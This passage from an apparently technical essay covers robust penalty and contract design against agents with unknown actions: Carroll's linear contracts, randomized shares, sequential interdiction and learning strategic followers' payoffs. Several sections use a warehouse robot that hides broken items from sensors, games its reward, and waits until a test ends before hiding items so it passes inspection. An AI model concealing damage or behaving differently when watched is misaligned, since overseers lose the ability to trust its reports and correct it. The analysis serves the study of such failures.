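The margin was largest on the network, at 1.333. On the 6-by-6 grid it was only 0.087, about 2% of the reward the defender had placed. Even that small margin helped against the hostile attacker described earlier. When he could give up a thousandth of a unit, the largest-margin design kept 0.379, compared with 0.107 for the standard design.

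Both designs failed under heavy noise on the grids. On the 6-by-6 grid, no design would have helped, since even a defender who knew that τ = 0.1 and designed for it would have got only 0.0013. On the 10-by-10 grid, she would have got 0.194. The failures probably come from the way the model defines noise. An attacker with τ = 0.1 and four directions to choose from earns an entropy bonus of up to 0.14 at every step until he reaches a goal, which ends the game. Before discounting, about 15 steps of wandering are worth as much to him as the larger decoy on the 6-by-6 grid. He therefore has little reason to reach a target, unlike an attacker who heads for one and makes small mistakes on the way.

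The program needed only modest extra computing to approximate the largest margin. It took 10 to 20 steps, each lasting between 0.2 seconds and about six minutes on a laptop. The tests did not include human attackers.

### Several agents at once

With several followers, a leader has to guard against more than one agent's small errors, because the followers react to each other. Li and colleagues study a leader who expects the worst from her followers. In one example, a leader chooses between two rules, and her payoff is minus the total her two followers receive. Under the first rule, the followers can settle on 2 each or 3 each. Under the second, they can settle on 1 each or 100 each. An optimistic leader picks the second rule, hoping to lose only 2, but both followers prefer 100, so she loses 200. A cautious leader picks the first rule and can't lose more than 6.

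They then widen the worst case to near-equilibria, in which no follower could gain more than a small ε by changing his choice alone. In another example, two followers each choose a number from zero upwards, and each gets

a₁a₂ / ((1 + a₁)(1 + a₂))

If either follower chooses zero, both get nothing whatever the other does, so zero for both is an equilibrium. It is the only one, because a follower whose counterpart chooses a positive number always gains a little by raising his own. A leader who considers only exact equilibria therefore expects both to choose zero, sets her own number at 2 and expects a payoff of 4. But if both followers choose very large numbers, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by going higher, and the leader gets about 0. If she had set her number at 1, she would have been sure of about 1.

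Shrinking ε doesn't close this gap, since the leader's guarantee stays at about 1 however small the followers' errors become and jumps to 4 only when they make none. In the games with one follower and finitely many actions, a positive inducibility gap prevents such a jump. Li and colleagues also derive equations for the cautious leader's value when everyone acts continuously over time. They call the derivation for the original game heuristic because it needs strong technical conditions that the game is unlikely to meet. A designer can therefore use their framing of the problem more readily than their solution.

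### Why a better optimizer does no harm

Suppose an upgrade cuts the most payoff a robot gives up through poor choices from 0.9 to 0.1. Every action within 0.1 of the best is also within 0.9 of it, so the upgrade can only remove actions from the near-optimal set, which can't lower the worst result over the set. A penalty that works for δ = 1 therefore works for every more accurate robot with the same actions, up to one that chooses perfectly, and the designer doesn't need to know exactly how accurate her robot is. The design at p = 4 failed after an upgrade because it relied on the robot overlooking a gain of 0.8.

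The guarantee is a lower bound, and the designer's actual result can still vary above it. Gan and colleagues construct games in which the robust design leaves several near-optimal responses that differ in value to the leader, so the follower may switch among them as it improves. This can't happen in the warehouse at p = 6.25, where the careful route is the only near-optimal response left.

### When is a new action just a payoff error?

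Sometimes a new action is effectively a listed action with a slightly different payoff. Suppose the robot finds a faster version of the shortcut, with a task value of 10.8 and one broken item. At p = 5 it would take this route and get 5.8. At p = 6.25 the faster shortcut gives it 4.55 and the careful route 4.75, so a robot that always chooses the best option takes the careful route. For that robot, the design for δ = 1 covers any variant of the shortcut that gives it less than 1 extra. If the robot also makes mistakes, they use up part of this tolerance and leave less for new variants.

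Treating a new action this way gives the right answer about the designer's loss only if the action is no worse for her than the one it stands for. The double load has a task value of 20 and breaks 2.5 items. At p = 6.25 the robot's payoff from it is 4.38, the same as from a shortcut misjudged by 0.63, and the robot stays careful. At p = 6 the payoff is 5, against 4.8 for the careful route, so the robot takes the double load. The designer then gets −30.30, while the worst result among her listed actions was −10.30. The bounds of Wu and Gan both measure the leader's loss from the worst result in their model, so they fail when an unlisted action is worse for the leader than anything on the list, even if the agent gains little by choosing it.

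Hiding a broken item is harder to treat as an error, because the size of the error depends on the penalty p. When hiding reduces the robot's payoff by 5.5, the robot gets 4.5 from hiding and 10 − p from taking the shortcut openly. If hiding is treated as a misjudged shortcut, the error is p − 5.5. The margin meant to absorb it is 0.8p − 4, so raising p by 1 increases the error by 1 but the margin by only 0.8. At p = 6.25 the error is 0.75 and the margin is 1. At p = 7.5 both are 2, and above that the error is larger.

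| Tolerance δ | Penalty p | Guaranteed result on the listed actions | Robot's payoff: careful | Robot's payoff: hide | Designer's result with a perfect chooser that can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | 1.69 | 4.75 | 4.5 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 1.63 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.63 or −10.38 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 1.56 | 4.25 | 4.5 | −10.44 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.50 | 4 | 4.5 | −10.50 |

Any tolerance above 2 makes the robot hide. But a cautious designer might well choose a tolerance of 4, because on paper it is only 0.25 worse than the ordinary optimum.

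If she adds hiding to her list, the calculation shows the danger. The robot's payoff from the careful route exceeds its payoff from the open shortcut by 0.8p − 4 and its payoff from hiding by 1.5 − 0.2p. The smaller of these margins is largest at p = 5.5, where both are 0.4. Idling can never be the robot's best choice, because hiding always gives it 4.5, and she can ignore idling for tolerances below 4.5. The inducibility gap among the remaining actions is then 0.4, a tenth of what it was. At δ = 0.4 she can still guarantee 1.73. At any higher tolerance, no penalty rules out both the shortcut and hiding, and her best guarantee is −10, which she gets by setting no penalty.

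## Can a design hold when the agent's full set of actions is unknown?

The penalties computed so far protect the designer only against actions she listed, or close variants of them. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) studies payments instead of penalties, and asks what the designer can guarantee herself if she knows some of the agent's actions and allows for any others.

The designer pays the agent according to his output y, because she can't see what he does. Each action costs the agent some amount c, which is never negative, and leads to each level of output with some probability. A contract w(y) states the pay for each output, and the pay can't be negative either. She knows a set A₀ of actions, and the true set A can be any set that contains A₀. She has no idea how likely the other actions are, so she judges a contract by its worst case:

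guarantee of w = lowest average of y − w(y), over every A that contains A₀

where the average is taken under the action the agent likes best in A. Both sides care only about averages. Carroll proves that no contract has a higher guarantee than the best linear one, w(y) = αy, which pays the agent a fixed share α of output.

### A contract tuned to one action

Suppose the designer knows that a contractor can do a job that costs him 9 in effort and yields 200 half the time and nothing otherwise. If his only other option is to stay at home, she should pay him 18 on success. He then earns 9 on average, which just covers his effort, and she keeps 100 − 9 = 91 on average.

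Now suppose he can also do almost nothing, at no cost, and still succeed 1% of the time. This pays him 0.18 on average, while the job leaves him with 0, so he does almost nothing. The designer gets 0.01 × (200 − 18) = 1.82. He would also choose a free action that succeeded even less often, so the contract guarantees her no positive payoff.

If she offers 30% of output instead, the job leaves him with 30 − 9 = 21. He will choose another action only if it also leaves him with at least 21. Since the cost of his effort can't be negative, his average pay must be at least 21. She keeps 70 for every 30 she pays him, so she gets at least 21 × 70/30 = 49. The worst case is an action that costs him nothing and yields slightly more than 70 on average.

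| Agent's share | Agent's payoff from the job | Designer's guarantee | Designer's result if he does the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0 | 0 | 91 |
| 20% | 11 | 44 | 80 |
| 30% | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| 40% | 31 | 46.5 | 60 |
| 60% | 51 | 34 | 40 |

The first row is the tuned contract, since 18 is 9% of 200. With only two possible outputs, it is also linear, and it fails because its share is too small. Carroll warns economists that the best linear contract for a known set of actions generally differs from the one with the best guarantee.

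If a known action yields E on average and costs c, the guarantee is

((1 − α)/α) × (αE − c)

which is largest at α = √(c/E), where it equals (√E − √c)². Here that is a share of 3/10 and a guarantee of (10 − 3)² = 49. If the designer knows several actions, she builds the contract around the one with the largest √E − √c, which need not be the most valuable. A job that yields 81 and costs 1 creates a surplus of only 80, compared with 91 for the first job, but it gives her a guarantee of (9 − 1)² = 64.

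### Why a fixed share does best

To see what goes wrong with other contracts, suppose output can also be 100, and the contract pays 50 for an output of 100 and 60 for 200. The job still leaves the contractor with 21. But a free action that yields 100 slightly more than 42% of the time now pays him more than 21, so he would choose it, and the designer would keep only about 21. She keeps so little because an output of 100 leaves her 1 for every 1 she pays, compared with 2.33 for an output of 200.

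Carroll repairs any such contract by finding its worst case and drawing a straight line that touches the contract there and lies on or above it everywhere else. In the example, the line pays the contractor half of every output. He earns at least as much as before at each output, so the least he will accept rises from 21 to 41. The designer now keeps as much as she pays, whatever the output, so her guarantee also rises from 21 to 41. If the line includes a fixed payment, she can drop it, because it doesn't affect what he does. She can then choose the best share, which is again 30%, with a guarantee of 49.

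When an agent has unknown options, the principal knows only the least payoff he will accept. A linear contract, which pays him a fixed share of output, converts that into a minimum payoff for her at the same rate for every output. Some other contracts can tie with the best linear one, but not if every known action, apart from doing nothing for free, could produce any of the possible outputs.

The worst case in this model may seem too pessimistic, since it includes a contractor who produces 70 with no effort. If the designer knows a minimum cost of producing output, a linear contract is still best, and her guarantee improves. For example, if each unit of average output costs the agent at least 0.04, the best share falls to about 26% and the guarantee rises to about 57. Carroll also shows that the theorem holds even if the agent has only one unlisted action, as long as that action could be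 almost anything. The theorem would no longer apply if the designer knew that every new action resembled a listed one.

### What the guarantee costs

In the example, a designer who offers 30% gives up 21 if the job turns out to be the contractor's only option. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) shows how much a designer can lose by using a linear contract when the model is correct. In its running example, the best contract gives the designer 3.5 and the best linear one gives her 3. In the worst cases, the best contract beats the best linear one by a factor equal to the number of actions.

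They also describe the drawbacks of the best contract. It can pay the agent less for a better result, and small changes in the costs or probabilities can stop it from working as intended. In their example, the contract worth 3.5 to the designer leaves the agent indifferent between two actions, and the designer gets 2.5 if the agent picks the other one.

Other kinds of ignorance also lead to linear contracts. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) derives them for a designer who knows which actions the agent can take but only the average result of each. Liu's *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) finds that they remain best when the designer hires one agent after another and sees what each one did.

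Extra knowledge can also overturn the result. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) studies a designer who knows that her agents are identical and can't affect each other's output. If she has to treat them alike, the contract with the best worst-case guarantee is never linear, and it ties each agent's pay to the others' performance. With two agents who each either succeed or fail, an agent earns more when the other succeeds.

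### Drawing the share at random

A designer can do better than with the best fixed share by drawing the contractor's share at random and telling him the result before he starts. Kambhampati (2022) proves this in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* whenever the best fixed share is above zero.

Suppose she flips a coin between offering 30% and 25%. With a fixed offer of 30%, the worst case would be a free action yielding 70; with 25%, it would be one yielding 64. If both actions are available and she draws 25%, the contractor still chooses the one yielding 70, because it is also free and pays him more. Output stays at 70 and she sometimes pays less for it, so her guarantee rises from 49 to 50.75.

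Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, find the best way to randomize. Every contract she might draw should still be linear, and the best guarantee is

max over α of (agent's best payoff from a known action at share α) / (−ln(1 − α))

For the contractor, this is the largest value of (100α − 9)/(−ln(1 − α)), about 60.7, reached at α = 0.39. The designer draws a share at random between 0 and 39%, with higher shares slightly more likely.

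| Contract | Designer's result if he can only do the job or stay home | Guarantee against any further actions |
|---|---|---|
| 18 on success | 91 | 0 |
| 30% share | 70 | 49 |
| 30% or 25%, by coin flip | 72.5 | 50.75 |
| best random share | 60.7 | 60.7 |

In this case, the random share guarantees the designer nearly a quarter more than the fixed share, and this percentage gain grows without limit as the cost of the known action approaches its output. If the job cost 81 instead of 9, a fixed share would guarantee her 1 and a random one about 4.7. But if the contractor turns out to have no other options, the best random share gives her less than the fixed 30% share does, partly because he stays at home whenever she draws a share below 9%.

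The gain also requires the contractor's options to be settled before she draws the share. If he looks for new tricks after he learns his share, the worst case can depend on the share drawn, and she is back at 49. The same problem arises when a robot trains on the penalty she has drawn, if its training determines which actions it discovers.

### From a share to a penalty

The warehouse robot's payoff can be split into a share of the designer's value and something else. Since she loses 20 for each broken item,

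R(a) − p × M(a) = (p/20) × (R(a) − 20 × M(a)) + (1 − p/20) × R(a)

At p = 5, the robot's payoff is 25% of her value plus 75% of the task value. Breaking things doesn't reduce the second part, which is why the double load attracts the robot. At p = 20, the robot's payoff is her value alone, so any action it prefers to the careful route leaves her with at least 1.00.

With accurate sensors, this is the best guarantee any penalty can give her against unknown actions. At p = 19, the robot would take an action that breaks 100 items if its task value were 1,906, leaving her with about −95. Above p = 20, she can lose a little if the robot takes a new action that is too cautious. Randomizing doesn't help, because any chance of a penalty below 20 exposes her to actions that break an enormous number of items.

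The contractor's designer stops at a 30% share because she pays it out of her own money. Reward points aren't money, so the warehouse designer can give the robot 100% of her value and lose only a little to the penalty. Economists call the equivalent for people "selling the firm". The contractor would pay the designer 91 up front and keep all the output, so she would have her 91 whatever he did. Carroll rules this out by assuming that pay can't be negative, since a contractor may not have 91 to lose.

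Selling the firm also fails when the designer has her own work to do, like a franchisor who advertises the brand. *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (Carroll and Bolte, 2023) allows negative pay but requires the designer to supply a costly input first. The best contract is then a fixed fee plus the largest share for the agent that still leaves the designer willing to supply the input. If the input cost her 20 in the contractor example, his share would be about 77%. But when she can choose among several inputs and picks the one with the best worst case, linear contracts may no longer be best.

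### When the agent can't lose

Some training setups limit a robot's losses. Suppose the software records any negative payoff as 0. At p = 20, the careful route earns the robot 6 on the 80% of trips where it breaks nothing and 0 on the rest, an average of 4.8. Suppose the robot then finds a gamble with a 10% chance of a task value of 100 and a 90% chance of delivering nothing and breaking 10 items. The gamble earns 10 on average, so the robot takes it, and the designer gets −171.

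A larger penalty changes nothing, because the robot doesn't bear losses below zero. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes the same problem for an agent that stops once it runs out of resources, while the designer must bear the losses that follow.

Paying the agent a share of the result can still work when he can't be charged for losses, provided the designer counts the share from the worst possible result instead of from zero. But this becomes expensive if the worst result is very bad. If the contractor could cause a loss of 200, the designer would have to pay him a share of everything above −200. The best share would be 17%, she would pay him 52 on average instead of 30, and her guarantee would fall from 49 to about 5. If he could cause a loss of 500, her guarantee would be negative, and she would be better off not hiring him.

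### Agents that dislike risk or make mistakes

The calculation also assumes that the agent cares only about average pay. A contractor might instead value pay by its square root. Under a 30% share, an even chance of being paid 60 or nothing would then be worth the same to him as 15 for certain, even before he counts his effort. He would switch to a safe action that takes no effort and yields slightly more than 50, and the designer would keep about 35 instead of 49. Carroll notes that if the designer knows how both sides value money, the best contract is a straight line in those values. Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent to maximize average reward, so a robot is more likely than a person to fit the basic model.

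The contractor's mistakes do limited harm. If he may fall short of his best payoff by up to 7, the designer can treat the job as costing him 16 instead of 9. The best share then rises to 40% and the guarantee falls to (10 − 4)² = 36. The shortfall only needs to be limited on average, because her payoff is proportional to his pay.

Impatience has a similar effect. If the designer pays the 30% share late and the contractor counts it at half its value, the job is worth only 6 to him. He would then accept a free action that yields slightly more than 40, and she would keep about 28.

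All of this assumes that the known action is available. If a fallen shelf blocks the careful route, the warehouse robot's best listed payoff at p = 20 is 0, from idling, and the designer's guarantee drops from 1 to −1.

### What hidden damage breaks

When the robot hides a broken item, it still chooses its best action, cares only about its average payoff and can lose points. But the assumption that the designer shares her true result with it fails, because she can share only what the sensors record. At p = 20, the robot prefers hiding to the careful route, but the designer can no longer infer anything about her own payoff from the robot's higher one.

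Carroll's model can represent the robot's gain from hiding the item as a private benefit, meaning a gain that isn't part of the output. The robot avoids a penalty of 20 and gives up 5.5, so its private benefit is 14.5. Such benefits also arise when an agent has other interests. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that values both the firm's expected profit and its own score on an unauthorized task.

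The designer can allow for private benefits if she knows how large they can be. Suppose the contractor could spend his time on something that is worth 25 to him and yields nothing for her. Under a 30% share he would do that instead of the job, which leaves him with only 21. If she knows that no private benefit exceeds 25, she can treat the job as costing 34, offer a share of 58% and guarantee herself about 17. Once the possible benefit reaches 91, the whole surplus from the job, no contract guarantees her anything. The hiding robot is well past that point, because its private benefit is 14.5 and the careful route is worth only 2. Carroll says his model doesn't suit cases where the agent might steal all the output.

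A larger share can make things worse, as a larger penalty did in the warehouse. Suppose the contractor can fake a success for 40. At a 20% share, a fake success pays him 40, so he gains nothing by faking, and the designer is still guaranteed 44. At 30% it pays him 60, so he fakes a success after every failure. The designer then gets 40 if the contractor does the job, and about −5 in the worst case. Lauzier (2021), in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, studies the trade-off between encouraging effort and preventing manipulation of the reported profit. If the cost of manipulation rises at a constant rate, the best contract leaves no reason to manipulate, but if it rises at an increasing rate, the best contract sometimes allows some manipulation.

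A design can hold only if the designer has some idea of what faking costs the contractor. If the contractor might be able to fake successes for free, any positive share could leave the designer paying for nothing, so the best payoff she can guarantee is 0.

The warehouse designer still has a guarantee if she can limit how much damage could go unrecorded. At p = 20, each item the robot might hide lowers her guarantee by 20. If it can hide at most one per trip, the guarantee falls from 1 to −19.

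## Can the designer learn what the agent is like and redesign in time?

A designer who deals with the same agent repeatedly can set a rough penalty, watch what the agent does and revise the penalty. Operations researchers study a simple version of this process called sequential interdiction. A leader who knows only part of a road network blocks some of its roads, and a follower then travels through what is left. The leader learns that a road exists when the follower uses it. Blocking a road is like setting a penalty so large that the agent would never choose to incur it.

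Borrero, Prokopyev and Sauré, in *Sequential Interdiction with Incomplete Information and Learning*, analyse leaders who follow a greedy and robust policy. Each round, such a leader blocks whatever would hurt the follower most according to her current map, assuming the highest possible cost for any road whose cost to him is uncertain. When she sees both the roads he uses and what they cost him, she matches a fully informed leader after at most as many rounds as there are activities open to him, which in a road network are the roads. No other policy has a better worst case.

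The number of roads limits the number of surprises. To see why, let z be the cost per trip that a fully informed leader could force on the follower.

1. The leader's map leaves out some of his roads, so he looks worse off on the map than he is. The cost she expects to force on him is therefore at least z.
2. If he pays less than z, he must have used a road that she didn't know or whose cost she had overestimated.
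3. She then adds that road and its true cost to her map, so each road can surprise her in this way only once.

The bound depends on the number of combinations of place and action rather than the number of policies, which makes it much smaller than it might be. A robot with 10 actions in each of 20 places has 10²⁰ fixed policies but only 200 such combinations. If the designer could block these one at a time and saw each one the robot used, she would be surprised at most 200 times.

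*Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information* is the earlier version of this work for networks. According to Ketkov and Prokopyev's summary of its results in *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information*, no policy, greedy or not, beats all the others on every network that fits what the leader knows. But for any policy that isn't both greedy and robust, some greedy and robust policy does better on at least one such network.

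The guarantees also depend on what the leader can see. According to *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information and Limited Feedback*, greedy policies can need an exponential number of rounds when feedback is limited, though some kinds of randomized feedback reduce the expected number to a polynomial. The warehouse robot that hides a broken item gives the designer no feedback at all, because the sensors record a perfect trip, so its behavior could differ from her predictions every day without her finding out.

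### A smuggler who plans ahead

These guarantees assume that the follower takes the cheapest open route each time. Ketkov and Prokopyev ask what the follower could gain by planning for later rounds. In their example, a smuggler can take a route through points 1, 2, 3 and 4 at a cost of 3. Two other routes, 1-2-4 and 1-3-4, cost 4 each, and a detour through point 5 costs M, which can be any number above 5 and is set to 20 here. The patrol starts out knowing none of the roads and can block two per round. When several pairs of roads look equally good to the patrol, it blocks the pair that hurts the smuggler most.

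A greedy smuggler takes the cheapest route, 1-2-3-4, and pays 3. The patrol learns those three roads and blocks 1-2 and 3-4, which closes all three cheap routes. He then pays 20 for the detour, or 23 in total. A strategic smuggler takes 1-2-4 first and pays 4. The patrol blocks the two roads it saw, and he takes 1-3-4 for another 4, or 8 in total. By paying 1 more in the first round, he kept the patrol from learning about road 3-4, which he used in the second.

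This advantage doesn't grow with the number of rounds. In a second version, the patrol starts out knowing five of the roads and play goes on for many rounds. The greedy smuggler pays 3 in the first round and 20 in every later round, while the strategic one pays 4 in each of the first two rounds and 20 in every later round. Planning ahead saves him M − 5 = 15 in total for any game of two or more rounds.

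The three-step argument explains this, because it doesn't depend on why the follower chose his route. Here z is 20 and three roads are missing from the patrol's map, so no smuggler can have more than three cheap rounds. The greedy smuggler gets one and the strategic smuggler gets two. However, when a follower's cost is exactly what the leader predicted, she knows her design is optimal only if he is greedy. A strategic follower might accept that cost to keep a cheaper route secret for later.

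Finding the best plan for the smuggler is NP-hard even with two rounds, so Ketkov and Prokopyev wrote a program that looks two rounds ahead and compared it with greedy play on random networks. The table shows results for ten rounds, averaged over ten batches of 50 networks.

| Type of network | Roads blocked per round | Planning ahead did better | Same | Planning ahead did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
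| Layers of points | 1 | 5.2% | 94.4% | 0.4% |
| Layers of points | 4 | 31.4% | 53.2% | 15.4% |
| Layers of points | 10 | 61.8% | 14.3% | 23.9% |
| Roads placed at random | 10 | 41.6% | 40.2% | 18.2% |
| A few busy hubs | 10 | 57.8% | 19.7% | 22.4% |

Planning ahead sometimes did worse because the program looks only two rounds ahead in a ten-round game. With only two rounds to play, it never did worse. The same trends held when the interdictor misread the costs of newly discovered roads by up to 20%, but some figures changed a lot. On layered networks with four roads blocked per round, planning ahead did better in 49.6% of cases with these errors, compared with 31.4% without them. The percentages measure how often planning ahead helped, but not by how much.

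Planning helped the evader more often when the interdictor could block more roads. Ketkov and Prokopyev conclude that extra enforcement may lead evaders to act strategically, which makes a simple greedy response less effective. But their evader has the large advantage of knowing the whole network, the interdictor's budget and that she always responds greedily.

### Why mistakes reveal payoffs

Interdiction reveals which options an agent has. A penalty designer may also want to know how much the agent values each option, but a perfectly rational agent's choices reveal little about that. At a penalty of p = 8, a perfectly rational warehouse robot always takes the careful route, so the designer learns only that it prefers that route. To learn by how much, she has to change the penalty until the robot switches.

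A robot that follows the logit formula gives away more. If it takes the careful route with probability P(careful) and the shortcut with probability P(shortcut), then

log(P(careful) / P(shortcut)) = λ × (payoff from careful − payoff from shortcut)

At p = 8 and λ = 1, the robot takes the careful route on 90.7% of trips and the shortcut on 8.2%. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these rates is 2.4, which is the true difference between the payoffs of 4.4 and 2. The designer can therefore learn this difference by observing the robot for long enough under a single penalty.

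Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) generalize this idea in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*. If the leader has m actions and can see the follower's exact choice probabilities, the leader can recover all the payoff differences that affect the follower's behaviour by playing m different strategies, however many actions the follower has. Earlier methods that assumed perfect rationality needed far more observations, in the worst case a number that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

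In practice the leader sees single choices, not probabilities. The number of observations she needs then grows in proportion to

m × log(mn/q) / (ρε²)

where n is the number of follower actions, q is the accepted chance of failure, ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower takes any action, and ε/λ is the permitted average error in the payoffs. With ten actions on each side, q = 0.05, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 76,000, apart from a constant factor. If the rarest action has a probability of 1% instead of 10%, it comes to ten times as many.

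As an agent becomes more rational, it chooses its worse options less often and ρ shrinks. In simulations with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the researchers' basic method worked well for values of λ between 0.5 and 16. For more rational followers, they added a step that tries a different leader strategy whenever the follower keeps choosing the same action. This helped, but the method still performed worse as the follower approached perfect rationality. The researchers didn't test it on human players because they couldn't get access to the existing data.

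They also assume that the leader knows λ. From choice frequencies at one penalty, a designer can infer only λ multiplied by the payoff gap, so one who believes λ is 1 when it is 2 would estimate every gap at twice its true size. The warehouse designer can avoid this error by trying two penalties, because she knows that each unit of penalty widens the gap between the careful route and the shortcut by 0.8. If the logarithm rises from 2.4 at p = 8 to 5.2 at p = 11.5, it has risen by 0.8 per unit, so λ is 1.

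### Paying for information

The designer learns more from some penalties than from others. Chen and colleagues have the leader choose the action with the most Fisher information, which measures how much an observation is expected to narrow down an unknown quantity. In the logit model, the Fisher information about the shortcut's value is λ² × P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of taking the shortcut. At λ = 1, the information is 0.25 at p = 5 and about 0.0053 at p = 11.5, so the designer learns as much about the shortcut's value from one trip at p = 5 as from about 47 trips at p = 11.5.

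But at p = 5 the robot takes the shortcut half the time, and each trip gives her 5.55 less on average than at p = 11.5. Chen and colleagues therefore also propose a version that weighs the leader's losses against what she learns. They prove that its estimates approach the true values as the number of rounds grows. In their simulations, a leader using this version reached the best design sooner than one who didn't explore.

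Noise can also reveal an action to the designer before it becomes the agent's best choice. Suppose p = 6 and the robot would have to give up 8 in reward to hide a broken item. Its payoff from hiding is 2, compared with 4.8 from the careful route, so a perfect chooser would never hide one. A robot with λ = 1 hides one on about 4% of trips. If the designer looks under the shelves now and then, she can board them up before an upgrade lets the robot hide items with little loss of reward. With a sharper robot, she would get no warning until the upgrade.

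### Learning from an agent that expects to be studied

An agent that cares about future rounds has a reason to mislead a designer who is studying it. A well-known result in economics is that a seller who meets the same buyer repeatedly can't beat the best fixed price by adjusting her price to his behaviour. Suppose she doesn't know whether he values her product at 8, 35 or 96, each equally likely. The best fixed price is 96, which earns her 32 per round on average. If she starts at 96 and plans to drop to 35 when he refuses, a buyer who values the product at 96 will refuse too, because he gains nothing by paying 96 and can wait for the lower price.

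Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, find that this result is unusual. Suppose a seller can offer only prices of 22, 40 and 61, or a lottery over them that the buyer must accept or refuse before the draw. Her best fixed offer is a lottery with an average price of 35, which earns 23.33 per round. Over two rounds she can earn more by starting at 61 and offering the lottery only if the buyer refuses. A buyer with a value of 96 gains 35 in each round by paying 61, or 70 in total. If he refused the first offer to get the lottery, he would gain only 61 on average. He therefore pays 61, and the seller's average earnings rise to 26.17 per round.

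Learning works here because the buyer would lose more by lying than he would gain. It would stop working if the seller used the information too generously. For example, with three rounds and the lottery available in both rounds after a refusal, the same buyer would gain 122 by refusing once but only 105 by paying 61 each time.

Albert and colleagues prove that learning is possible in any game that meets one condition. At the leader's best fixed strategy, some group of follower types must respond with actions that no other type uses, and the leader must prefer a different strategy against that group. The leader plays the fixed strategy until the last round and changes it only if the follower has behaved like a member of the group throughout. To imitate the group, another type would have to give up some payoff in every earlier round to gain something in the last one.

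They generated 100 random games for each combination of 5, 10 or 15 actions per side to see how often the condition holds.

| Number of follower types | Games out of 100 that met the condition |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33 to 73 |
| 3 | 52 to 91 |
| 4 | 57 to 95 |
| 5 | 60 to 99 |

These figures are minimums, because learning can also work in games that fail the condition, such as the one with three prices. But they count any improvement, no matter how small, and the strategy used in the proof improves only the last round. Optimal policies can gain much more. In a version of the game of chicken, the leader's average payoff rose from 0.17 in a single round to 0.61 over five, though part of the gain may come from her promises about later rounds rather than from learning.

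Penalty design may be harder than a random game. Pricing fails the condition because the best price leaves one type of buyer indifferent between buying and not buying, so that type's possible responses overlap with every other type's. A designer who sets the smallest penalty that deters a given type of robot also leaves that type indifferent.

The designer must also be able to commit herself in advance. If an employee knows that his manager will raise his target whenever he does well, he has a reason to work slowly. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A designer who revises the penalty as soon as she learns something about the agent gives a far-sighted agent the same reason to hold back.

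### Keeping up with an agent that adapts

Never revising the design can be worse. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models a regulator whose adversary watches her interventions and adapts after a delay. Her regret is how much more she loses to missed detections and false alarms than she would have under the best single policy in hindsight. If she keeps a fixed threshold, her regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the adversary learns to evade it and can keep doing so.

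The regret bound for a regulator who keeps learning has two parts. The first grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average per round shrinks to zero. The second is the adversary's delay in adapting times the number of rounds times (1 − γ)², where a γ close to 1 means that the regulator acts on early signals. With a delay of one round, the second part adds 0.01 per round at γ = 0.9 and 0.0001 at γ = 0.99, apart from constants. The gap never quite closes, but a quick response keeps it small. Oddly, the bound gets worse when the adversary takes longer to adapt.

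### When a patch creates new options

In the interdiction model, blocking a road never creates a new one, so the number of possible surprises falls. By Lenat's account, new surprises did appear in the naval wargame that Eurisko played, when the organizers slowed the swap between damaged ships and fuel tenders. The rules had explicitly allowed that swap, but before Eurisko, players had used it only in desperation, near the end of near-stalemates.

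The patches changed which fleets worked well together, so the organizers could not assume that each fix left fewer surprises. This is a single case, reported by the program's author, who had reason to find its tricks impressive. The organizers also had good conditions for redesign, since they could see every fleet and a bad season would only spoil a tournament.

### The dispute over redesign

Many engineers expect to handle stronger agents the way they handle current ones, by testing each version and fixing what goes wrong. Critics reply that an agent will keep finding the nearest unblocked strategy. A patch can therefore look successful until the agent's abilities jump, they argue, and by then a mistake may be impossible to undo.

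The warehouse shows what the engineers need. Suppose an upgrade arrives every 30 days, and each one gives the robot a new way to hide broken items that beats the careful route at p = 5. Until the designer finds and blocks it, she gets −10.25 a day instead of 1.75. If this takes her d days, her average daily result is

1.75 − 12 × d/30

The designer gets 0.95 if she needs two days to redesign and −2.25 if she needs ten. If she needs more than about 4.4 days, she does better leaving the robot off. Faster upgrades shorten that limit in proportion. Redesign therefore has to be quick relative to upgrades, and each fix has to last. Extra rounds alone don't guarantee this, since revised rewards rarely moved closer to the reference reward in the benchmark for iterative reward design.

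The designer also needs failures to be visible during testing. Suppose the robot can gain 0.5 a day by hiding items instead of being careful. The designer inspects daily during a 30-day test and every ten days afterwards, and permanently blocks any hiding she finds. Hiding items during the test gains the robot 0.5 once, but waiting until the test is over can gain it up to 5 before an inspection. A robot that looks only a week ahead would hide items early in the test and be caught, while one that looks 40 days ahead would wait and pass the test.

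The critics' case holds even if most patches work, provided that at some point an agent gains a harmful option in one step, without a milder version appearing first, and uses it before anyone can respond. The sudden drops in the traffic experiments make such a gain plausible, since the behavior of smaller networks gave no sign that cars would later stop on the ramp. But the drops don't show that an agent would act before anyone could respond, because they happened in simulation, where researchers could have reset the cars and tried again.

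Whether a failure can be undone matters most when there are many upgrades. If each upgrade has a 1% chance of causing permanent damage before the designer reacts, the chance of avoiding such damage across 50 upgrades is about 61%. For the warehouse, a fire that costs 10,000 would cancel more than 15 years of careful days at 1.75 each. The designer can limit the damage by letting each new version carry only cheap goods at first, but that protects her only if the robot behaves the same way when the goods are expensive.

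Even the critics accept that an agent might be safe to patch indefinitely if it keeps checking new plans with people, doesn't hide its intentions, lets its designers change its goals, and does nothing disastrous in the meantime. Most of these conditions concern how the agent behaves towards its designers, and a penalty on broken items doesn't ensure them.
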